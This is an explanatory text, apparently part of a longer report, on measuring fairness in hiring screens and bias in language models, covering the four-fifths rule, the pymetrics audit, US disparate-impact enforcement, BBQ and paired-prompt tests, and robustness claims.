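The two main exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. A yes-or-no tool can also be an exception if it only has to meet equalized odds and predictive parity. A screen that never selects an unqualified person has a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so it can meet both criteria even if it misses the same share of qualified people in each group, such as half. A company with plenty of good applicants might come close to this, but it would reject many people who could do the job.

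A common reply to these theorems is that nobody needs exact equality and approximate fairness is often attainable. This is right when base rates are close. If 45% of group B were qualified instead of 30%, the same error rates would give group B a precision of 77%, compared with 80% for group A, and an impact ratio of 0.94, and few people would object to those gaps.

With base rates of 50% and 30%, whether the two groups' results can be approximately equal depends on how large a gap is allowed. A stricter cut-off for group B might select 106 qualified people and 45 unqualified ones. The gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision would then be about 9, 7 and 10 points. If group A's results stayed the same, no cut-off for group B could keep all three gaps within five points. Even with the most favourable rates that limit allows, a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive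 rate of 15%, group B's precision would be only 71%, which is still more than five points below group A's.

The compromise also rejects 14 more qualified people from group B and lowers the impact ratio to 0.60. And Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. Improving the model for everyone reduces some of the conflict. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, the precision gap shrinks from 17 points to 6, but the impact ratio falls to 0.64.

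The theorems also take the labels as given. Suppose 200 people in group B were really qualified, but the recruiters wrongly marked 50 of them as unqualified. If the screen selected those 50 at the same 20% rate as the other people marked unqualified, it selected 10 of them. Its real true positive rate for group B was then (120 + 10) / 200 = 65%, although the company's table shows 80%. A difference in base rates can therefore reflect the applicants themselves, how recruiters judged them, or both. It makes sense to investigate that difference before accepting a trade-off because of it.

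### Which metric suits which decision

In hiring, selection rates are the easiest metric to start with because the company has them as soon as the screen has run. A large gap between groups is a good reason to look for job requirements that exclude people needlessly. But if the company can judge qualifications reliably, the true positive rate is closer to what most people mean by a fair chance at a job. I would not make precision the main test, because recruiters can catch unqualified people at the next stage, while rejected applicants usually get no second look.

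In lending, precision and calibration matter more. Someone who gets a loan they cannot repay may end up worse off than if the lender had refused, and a lender that sets interest rates by the probability of default will overcharge a group whose risk it overestimates. Equal opportunity still matters to creditworthy people who are turned down, but the lender's records don't show how many of them there are. Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have repaid. If none would have, the true positive rate is 100%, and if all would have, it is 540 / 940, or 57%. A comparison between groups means little when each group's rate could be anywhere in a range that wide.

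In medicine, equal selection rates are often the wrong aim, because some diseases are more common in some groups. For a cancer screening test, the true positive rate usually matters most, since missing a tumour is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The false positive rate becomes more important when the next step is risky, such as surgery. If doctors and patients use a score to decide on a treatment, it needs to be calibrated for people like the patient. The score must also predict the right outcome, unlike the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which predicted costs instead of health needs.

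### The four-fifths rule and its significance test

US employers have long used a simpler standard, the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) combines the rule with a test of statistical significance, so a low ratio counts only if it is unlikely to be due to chance.

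The test compares the gap in selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, the pooled selection rate is

*p̂* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

and the test statistic is

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

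A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. For the hiring screen, *p̂* = 690 / 1,500 = 0.46, and

*z* = 0.12 / √(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 4.4

If the screen were equally likely to select people from either group, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 100,000. The screen therefore shows adverse impact, even though it treats equally qualified people from both groups alike on average.

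The ratio and the test make up for each other's weaknesses. If an employer selects five of ten people from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6 but *z* is only 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If it selects 50% of one group and 49% of another, with 100,000 people in each, *z* is 4.5 but the ratio is 0.98, and the gap is probably too small to justify an investigation.

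The rule still gives some odd results. A screen that selects 98% of one group and 90% of another passes with a ratio of 0.92, although people in the second group are rejected five times as often. A screen that selects 2% of one group and 1.5% of another fails with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is half a percentage point. The limit of 0.8 is also a convention. The hiring company could reach it by selecting ten more people from group B, qualified or not, which would raise that group's selection rate to 40%.

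The ratio ignores qualifications, so the perfect screen described above would fail the rule with a ratio of 0.60, while a lottery would pass. The rule is therefore better for deciding when to investigate than for judging whether a screen is biased. If the ratio is 0.76, the company should ask why fewer people from group B meet its requirements, and whether the job needs all of those requirements.

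### How the unit of analysis decides the result

Before anyone can calculate an impact ratio, they have to decide which applications to count together. The screen's 1,500 applications were for similar jobs, so suppose there were two, a warehouse job for which it selected 60% of applicants and an office job for which it selected 20%:

| | Group A: selected / applied | Group B: selected / applied | Impact ratio |
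|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 450 / 750 = 60% | 135 / 225 = 60% | 1.00 |
| Office job | 50 / 250 = 20% | 55 / 275 = 20% | 1.00 |
| Both together | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 190 / 500 = 38% | 0.76 |

The screen selects the same share of both groups for each job. The combined ratio is low only because people from group B more often applied for the job that was harder to get. An auditor would report adverse impact if they pooled the applications, but not if they looked at each job separately.

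Pooling can also hide adverse impact, as Bommasani and colleagues found in real data. They studied pymetrics, a company whose software assesses job applicants through online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role being filled from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and, in the version the researchers analysed, recommended those who scored above 0.5.

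The data included 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Among applicants who reported their race, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, well above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar overall results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

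Bommasani and colleagues then repeated the calculation for each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. In the comparison involving Black applicants, 17.6% of the 772 such positions had both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. Some of these results would be flukes, because hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance.

To deal with this, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each test has a *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. The researchers ranked the *p*-values from all *m* tests from smallest to largest and found the last one, at place *k*, that was no larger than 0.05 × *k* / *m*. They counted only the first *k* results as significant, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among them to at most 5%. After the correction,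 10.6% of the positions still showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and 5.3% of 883 positions showed it on Asian applicants.

These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people (39,986), and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. They also received 14.74% of all applications from Asian people (115,317), and 18.53% of Asian applicants applied to at least one. If the models for these positions had recommended each group at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

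Grouping the positions by occupation again hid most of the problem. The ratios for Black and Asian applicants stayed below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. To show how grouping can hide discrimination, the researchers describe software that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. Its overall selection rates for men and women could be equal, even though it discriminates in every job.

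The US guidelines apply to each job separately, so the analysis by position fits them better. It also better reflects an applicant's situation, since a Black applicant whom one model unfairly rejects gains nothing if another model favours Black applicants for a different job. By contrast, official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let auditors combine data from several employers.

About 62% of applicants in the study did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups, so the extent of adverse impact is uncertain, although the researchers expect they underestimated it. They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not compare true positive rates or precision. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps. The results are strong evidence of unequal selection rates, but they don't establish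 that any employer broke the law.

Decisions can also be analyzed per applicant, across all the jobs each person applies for. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If the ten decisions were independent and each had the models' average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about one such applicant in 6,000 would be rejected every time. The researchers also calculated the expected share using each position's actual rejection rate, and it was still well below what they observed. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies.

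The likely reason is that pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for later applications within 330 days. Someone whose results scored poorly with one model would often score poorly with similar models. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But an applicant would have had to apply to 25 positions to get the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An impact ratio can't detect this, because the people rejected everywhere they apply may come from all groups equally.

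### US enforcement since 2025

In the United States, the four-fifths rule matters because of disparate impact, the legal doctrine that an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even without intending to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black people, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

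A case has three steps. Applicants from group B would first have to show that the hiring screen causes a disparate impact, probably using the ratio of 0.76 and the *z* of 4.4. The company would then have to show that the screen is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Its evidence that the screen selects 80% of qualified people but only 20% of unqualified ones would help. The applicants could still win by identifying a method that is equally effective and has less disparate impact, but that the company refuses to adopt.

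The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close nearly all pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), the workers were to get letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own.

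In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's approach unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office argues that employers who fear liability will choose people by race to avoid racial gaps in selection. It would presume that selection procedures are related to the job and hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to it. It would also require applicants to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an alternative would work just as well. The opinion is not a court ruling. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders replied that the opinion relies heavily on one justice's solo concurrence and conflicts with decades of Supreme Court decisions.

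The worry about incentives has some basis, because a company that selected ten more people from group B only to reach a ratio of 0.8 would be choosing them because of their group. But the company could also respond to a low ratio by dropping a requirement unrelated to the job, which would help qualified people from every group. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues for keeping the doctrine on similar grounds. She argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and that existing civil-rights law is one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable.

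The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projected that a final rule would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. On 8 December 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. Investigators had often used these reports to decide which employers to look at first, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, says the agency can still subpoena such data during investigations.

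Title VII still applies, so applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact, and states can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. Seyfarth Shaw expects the EEOC's withdrawal to create an opening for private lawsuits over hiring software. Withdrawing the guidelines would also remove the standard method for defending a selection procedure, so National Law Review advises employers to keep analysing their data and retain validation records. An impact ratio of 0.76 is now less likely to bring a federal investigation of the hiring company, but applicants could still use it as evidence in a lawsuit.

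## Measuring bias in language models

All the metrics for the hiring screen are calculated from a table of whether each applicant passed. The assistant has no equivalent table because its answers have no single outcome to count. One user wants a cover letter and another wants advice about a rash, and a biased answer might be less accurate, more condescending or full of stereotypes. There is also no fixed population. The company knows who applied for its jobs, but the assistant's developer rarely knows which groups its users belong to, and many biased answers are about people who never use the assistant. The same request can also get a different answer each time, so a difference between two answers may be due to chance.

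*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers focus on gathering information, since they can't tailor a fairness rule to uses they don't yet know about. Developers mostly gather this information by inventing situations in which they control who the people are and which answers count as biased.

### Question sets with a correct answer

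The best-known question set is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates, nearly all based on a documented stereotype about a group in the United States, and expanded them into 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The model has to say who is bad at maths or, in another question, who is good at it. In the ambiguous versions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". In the unambiguous versions, the text adds that one child found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing, so the right choice is one of the two children.

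Both versions of the question are necessary because some models may choose the word "girl" regardless of the question. Such a model would answer "the girl" to both, and the two answers would cancel out in the score. Parrish and colleagues also varied which person the text mentions first. A program can score the model's choices by comparing them with the answer key.

The bias score uses only the answers that name a person:

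bias score = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1

It runs from −100%, when every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 100%, when every one fits it. For ambiguous questions, the researchers multiply this score by (1 − accuracy), because biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent.

Suppose a model gets 1,000 ambiguous questions and correctly answers "unknown" to 900. Of the other 100 answers, 80 fit the stereotype and 20 go against it. The score is (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.1 = 6%. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version of the benchmark, uses a simpler formula, (80 − 20) / 1,000, which also gives 6%.

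A second model might name a person 400 times, with 230 answers that fit the stereotype and 170 that don't. It would also score 6%, although it made four times as many baseless guesses as the first. A score near zero can likewise hide strong biases in opposite directions. Accuracy therefore has to appear next to the bias score, and Parrish and colleagues warn against taking a low score as proof that a model is unbiased.

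The models they tested in 2021 chose "unknown" in at most 67.5% of ambiguous cases, and up to 77% of their errors fitted the stereotype. Recent models do far better. Anthropic gives these results in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes its tests of the model:

| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, unambiguous | Bias score, ambiguous | Bias score, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
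| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03% | −0.91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10% | −1.84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 0.02% | −2.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 0.55% | 1.77% |

The older models did best when the text contained the answer, while these do worst there. Sonnet 5 gets more than a quarter of the unambiguous questions wrong, whereas the people who checked a sample of BBQ got about 4% of all questions wrong. The negative scores suggest one reason. Suppose the true answer fits the stereotype in 500 unambiguous questions and doesn't in another 500. If a model answers 440 of the first set and 460 of the second correctly, and says "unknown" to the rest, its score is 2 × 440 / 900 − 1 ≈ −2%. The model is slightly more likely to say "unknown" when the true answer matches a stereotype. This is a much smaller problem than the one Parrish and colleagues found,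 but a team that looked only at ambiguous questions would miss it.

BBQ's bias score also no longer distinguishes strong models from one another. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 1,800 BBQ questions. The confidence intervals for the bias score on unambiguous questions overlapped in all 15 pairs of models. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 95% and distinguished the models in seven pairs, but Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy partly tracks reasoning ability.

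Very weak models can look unbiased too. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports nearly neutral scores for models that mostly couldn't do the task. They answered 33% to 48% of unambiguous questions correctly, when guessing would give 33%. BBQ is probably still worth running on a capable model to catch a serious failure, but not to choose between good models.

The results in the table are for the model rather than the product, because Anthropic ran BBQ without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. A score that a developer obtains through the programming interface may not hold for the chatbot people use, as the title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) indicates.

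### Changing only a name or a group

A paired-prompt test is a rough check of counterfactual fairness. Researchers send a model the same request twice, changing only a name or a stated group. If the model returns a number, such as a rating for a CV, they can subtract one result from the other and don't need a grader. They have to repeat each request to allow for variation between runs.

Evaluators also have to choose what to compare. Webster compared CVs that carried male or female names with the same CVs without names. Gemini-fast rated an underqualified candidate lower when the CV had a name, whether male or female. Claude-fast rated a well-qualified candidate higher when the CV had a name of either kind. A test that compared only male names with female names could have missed both effects.

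Group averages can also hide large differences in the scores of individual CVs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) covers 5,000 CVs scored under names typical of different races and genders. In one condition, which used only part of a summary written by the model Gemma, the groups' average scores differed by at most 0.04 points. Yet for 14.0% of the CVs, the highest and lowest scores under different names were at least two points apart. Some of this spread may be ordinary variation between runs. But if a name lowers one applicant's score, a higher score for someone else in the same group can balance the average without helping that applicant.

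Another problem with tests that put two candidates side by side is that the order of the candidates affects the model's choice. Suppose a model has to choose between a White man and a Black woman with identical qualifications. It picks the man in 80 of 100 cases when he comes first and in 10 of 100 when he comes second. A team that always put him first would report a strong bias in his favour. Averaged over both orders, the model picks him 45% of the time, a slight bias towards the woman, but it picks whichever candidate comes first 85% of the time.

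Bhargava and colleagues found this pattern in all six models they tested. They wrote 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education and three other areas, each with two equally qualified people, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. When the privileged candidate always came first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to favour that candidate strongly whenever it treated the two differently. The researchers then reversed the order to separate the effect of position from the effect of group. In hiring, on a scale from −1 to 1, the model's preference for the first position was 0.80 and its preference between groups was −0.11, a slight lean towards the marginalised candidate.

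### Comparing the answers that different users get

A model could also treat its own users differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports a test for this. The user first gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o compares the answers and rates whether they differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype.

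The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers to them. The company considers them about ten times as difficult as normal requests, so it divides the result by ten before publishing it. If 5% of the test answers showed harmful differences, the published figure would be 0.5%. That could be about right for GPT-4o-mini, but a newer model may have different weak spots, and then the prompts and the factor of ten would fit it less well. Anyone comparing this figure with another company's would need to multiply it by ten first.

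The test covers only gender and stereotypes. If Ashley got worse medical advice than Brian, but in equally respectful language, the test would probably not detect the difference. To find it, a developer would need to use questions with known answers and compare the share the model gets right for each group of users.

### Political even-handedness

Developers can measure political bias by pairing requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them. Anthropic uses 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are similar in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. The three scores need to be read together, because a model that refused both requests would be even-handed but unhelpful.

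Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of a position.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced the test and reported results for six models from several companies. On the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. Scores for acknowledging opposing views were much lower, with Opus 4.1 highest at 46%. A model can do well on the main measure by writing two equally one-sided essays. That seems fine if users asked for one-sided essays, but less so if they wanted to understand an issue.

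OpenAI measures something else, so its results aren't comparable. Its researchers reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). They found the most bias in answers to emotionally charged prompts, usually as personal opinions, lopsided coverage or language that escalated the user's own. All the prompts were in American English and about US issues, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

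A model can also treat two requests equally and still answer inaccurately. If one request in a pair rests on a false claim about vaccines, a good answer to it should look quite different from a good answer to the other.

### When a model does the grading

Companies use models as graders because people would take far too long to read thousands of answers. Graders make mistakes, and the effect of the mistakes depends on whether they are the same for each group. Let *t* be the true share of biased answers, *s* the share of biased answers the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. The measured share is then

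*f* + *t* × (*s* − *f*)

which is the selection-rate formula again, with the grader in place of the hiring screen. If *s* is 80% and *f* is 5% for everyone, a true gap of 4 percentage points between two groups shrinks to 4 × 0.75 = 3 points. Unequal mistakes are worse. Suppose 4% of answers to both men and women are truly biased, and the grader catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers to men and 3% of those to women. It will report about 5% for men and 7% for women, a gap that doesn't exist.

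Checking graders against people helps, although how much depends on the task. Bhargava and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide which of two candidates an answer favoured. Claude agreed with one of the researchers, who knew the hypotheses but couldn't see its labels, on 98.8% of 720 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude on 99.2% of a similar sample. However, identifying who got the job is easy, and agreement on whether a fairytale is sexist would probably be lower. OpenAI states that GPT-4o's ratings in its test of user names were consistent with human ratings.

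Graders can also disagree about what counts as even-handed. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a subsample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and the original grader differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Evaluators have to decide whether such an answer counts as equal treatment.

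When a model compares two texts, its preference for the first or second position can also make the tested system appear to have a bias that it doesn't have. *Beyond the Name* (2026) checks for this by pairing each CV that hints at an ethnic background with the same CV without the hints, and showing the grader each pair in both orders. This doubles the number of comparisons, but anyone who publishes a side-by-side comparison should do it.

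### Whether short tests predict bias in real tasks

BBQ and similar tests use tasks that hardly anyone gives an assistant, such as guessing which of two unnamed children, a girl and a boy, is bad at maths. The results matter mainly if they predict what happens when people ask for something useful. Jacobs and Wallach call this predictive validity.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, used both short tests and realistic tasks to measure stereotypes about gender and occupation. They adapted three short tests from earlier work. One used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and measured whether models identified the person the pronoun referred to more accurately when the answer fitted a stereotype. The other two used the probability that a male or a female word would follow a phrase such as "accountant is". In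 the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and reading exercises for English learners, all about people in 40 occupations. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation, depending on the model, and counted pronouns to determine whether each text was about a man or a woman.

The study applied the same three measures to the short tests and the realistic tasks. If *m* and *w* are the shares of male and female results for an occupation, neutrality is the average of |*m* − *w*| over all occupations, with zero being ideal, and skew is the average of *m* − *w*. If a model makes 90% of engineers men and 90% of nurses women, its skew is zero because the two differences cancel out, but its neutrality score is 0.8. The third measure is the share of results that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it.

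Of three sizes of the Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. On three realistic tasks, each scored with three measures, it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would average three. Four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar pattern. Results were also inconsistent across the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories did little to predict the result for reading exercises.

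With only seven models from two families, a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed, and all seven models are now old. Still, more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. BBQ's bias score did not distinguish between Bhargava and colleagues' six models, but the models' decisions differed. When the two candidates differed in race, among other things, GPT-OSS 120B treated them unequally in 37% of scenarios and GPT-5.5 in 17%, though part of this comes from the preference for whichever candidate comes first. Adding realistic names to the scenarios lowered the rate of equal treatment by about six percentage points. In hiring, once the researchers had averaged over both orders, all six models tended to favour the marginalised candidate, which people might not expect from a test built around stereotypes against such candidates.

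Realistic tests of the same task can also give different results. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examined how 18 models screen anonymised CVs that contain small, job-irrelevant hints about a person's background. The measured bias differed substantially depending on whether the models chose between two CVs or scored all the CVs for a job to make a shortlist. It also tended to rise when the models had to give a reason, so asking for an explanation does not guarantee fairness.

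Anyone who cites a short test as evidence about a real use should therefore have to justify doing so. For the assistant, it would be better to find out what users commonly ask for and test that. Lum and colleagues single out a study of bias in AI-written letters of recommendation as close to their ideal. A developer could have the model write references for the same imaginary employee, described as a man in some and as a woman in others, and have people who don't know which is which judge how strongly each letter recommends the employee. The link to harm is clear because a weaker letter can keep someone from getting a job.

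### When groups should be treated differently

Most of these tests count any difference between groups as bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) found that 32 of the 37 language-model benchmarks it reviewed do this, and argues that it is often a mistake. US law allows a synagogue to prefer Jewish candidates when it hires an executive director, and the US draft applies to men but not women. A model that treats everyone the same gets questions about these cases wrong.

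Their alternative has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set the groups should be treated differently, and in the other half they shouldn't. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is

correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated the same)

If a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions, and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of the other 1,000, its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800 = 0.75. Random guessing scores about a third on both measures.

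Of ten models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked the fairest on BBQ and another existing test, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures of difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse. After receiving them, some models that had correctly stated that women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it.

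*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may recognise differences between groups after all, but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. Across four benchmarks and ten models, splitting the task into those two steps produced significantly better answers. If this is right, a low score depends partly on how researchers word the question, and a developer could raise it without retraining the model.

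A more basic objection is that the answers in four of the eight question sets depend on values. The other four cover facts, such as whether the law lets a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates. In one of the value-based sets, the official answer is that it is more harmful to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist than that an atheist is. Another covers when employers should make a greater effort to recruit an underrepresented group. People who think that fairness means ignoring group membership will reject some of the official answers. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that match their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

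Bhargava and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by separating prediction from decision. They first asked models which of two equally qualified candidates was likely to be chosen, and then which one should be. Their measure is the share of equal answers to the second question minus the share of equal answers to the first. It was 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often predicted discrimination but mostly recommended equal treatment, and −0.14 for GPT-5.5, which gave equal answers to nearly all the prediction questions. The measure is sensitive to wording. Removing one word, such as "should" or "likely", from a simplified prompt moved a model's result by up to 0.46. It also penalizes a model that declines to predict discrimination out of reasonable caution. But unlike BBQ, it can detect a model that hides a real inequality from a user who wants to know about it.

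In medicine, the distinction between justified and biased differences can affect treatment. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a 30-year-old woman has abdominal pain, and not when a man does, so a paired-prompt test that required identical advice would penalise the correct answer. But a model that treated a woman's pain as less serious than a man's would show the bias the test is meant to detect. Wang and colleagues' questions don't cover medical reasons for treating groups differently. A hospital would have to write its own questions, and doctors would have to decide in advance which differences between patients should change the advice.

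## Measuring performance and robustness

An assistant that treats all users alike could still be wrong half the time, or be right only when questions are worded in the usual way. Performance metrics measure how well a system does under ordinary test conditions. Robustness is how much of that performance remains when the inputs or conditions change, so measuring it requires a performance metric.

### Performance in ordinary conditions

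Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is the simplest metric, but it can mislead badly when the thing to detect is rare. The assistant's filter checks a million answers a month, of which 200 are harmful. Suppose it blocks 190 of those and 1,000 harmless ones. It gets 998,990 answers right, an accuracy of 99.90%. With no filter, the system would get 999,800 right, or 99.98%, so a team that looked only at accuracy would switch the filter off.

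Precision and recall avoid this problem because they leave out the harmless answers that the filter correctly lets through. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, here 190 / 200 = 95%. Precision is 190 / 1,190 = 16%, so about five in six blocked answers were harmless.

Averages can hide a group for which the system does badly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any group. Suppose 180 of the harmful answers are in English and 20 are in Swahili, and the filter blocks 178 of the English answers and 12 of the Swahili ones. Its accuracy on harmful answers is 95% overall but 60% in Swahili. This metric is noisy when groups are small. A developer who checks 50 languages with 20 answers each will nearly always find one that looks bad by chance.

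Calibration error measures how far a system's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. To calculate it, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluators sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compute

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

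Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, of which 26 (65%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so its confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average.

Calibration is as weak a guarantee here as it was for the hiring screen, since an assistant that was right 71% of the time and reported 71% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of zero. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

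### What a robustness claim has to contain

Nobody can check the statement "our filter is robust". Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system or component will keep up a stated behaviour, under stated conditions and by stated acceptance criteria. For the filter, a claim could look like this:

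| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Version 3 of the output filter, with its current cut-off |
| Behaviour | Blocks harmful answers |
| Conditions | Answers in French, German or Spanish, translated from the English test set |
| Acceptance criterion | Recall of at least 90% in each language, and no more than 3 points below recall in English |

The criterion needs both a minimum and a limit on the drop. If the company limited only the drop, a filter that caught 40% of harmful answers in English and 39% in French would pass. A filter that fell from 99% to 90% would pass if there were only a minimum, and nobody would investigate why it did so much worse in French. Under the International Organization for Standardization's draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), an organisation would call a neural network robust in some respect if its performance fell by less than a threshold the organisation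 had chosen before the test.

Owotogbe and colleagues studied what an audit of such claims should involve. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and drew 43 requirements from them, such as stating which kinds of failure an audit leaves out and why. In July and August 2026, they asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements counted as strongly supported.

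The survey measured agreement with the requirements, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits. It is also easy to agree that an audit should be well documented. Only about 8% of the people invited replied, and they were probably keener on robustness audits than most.

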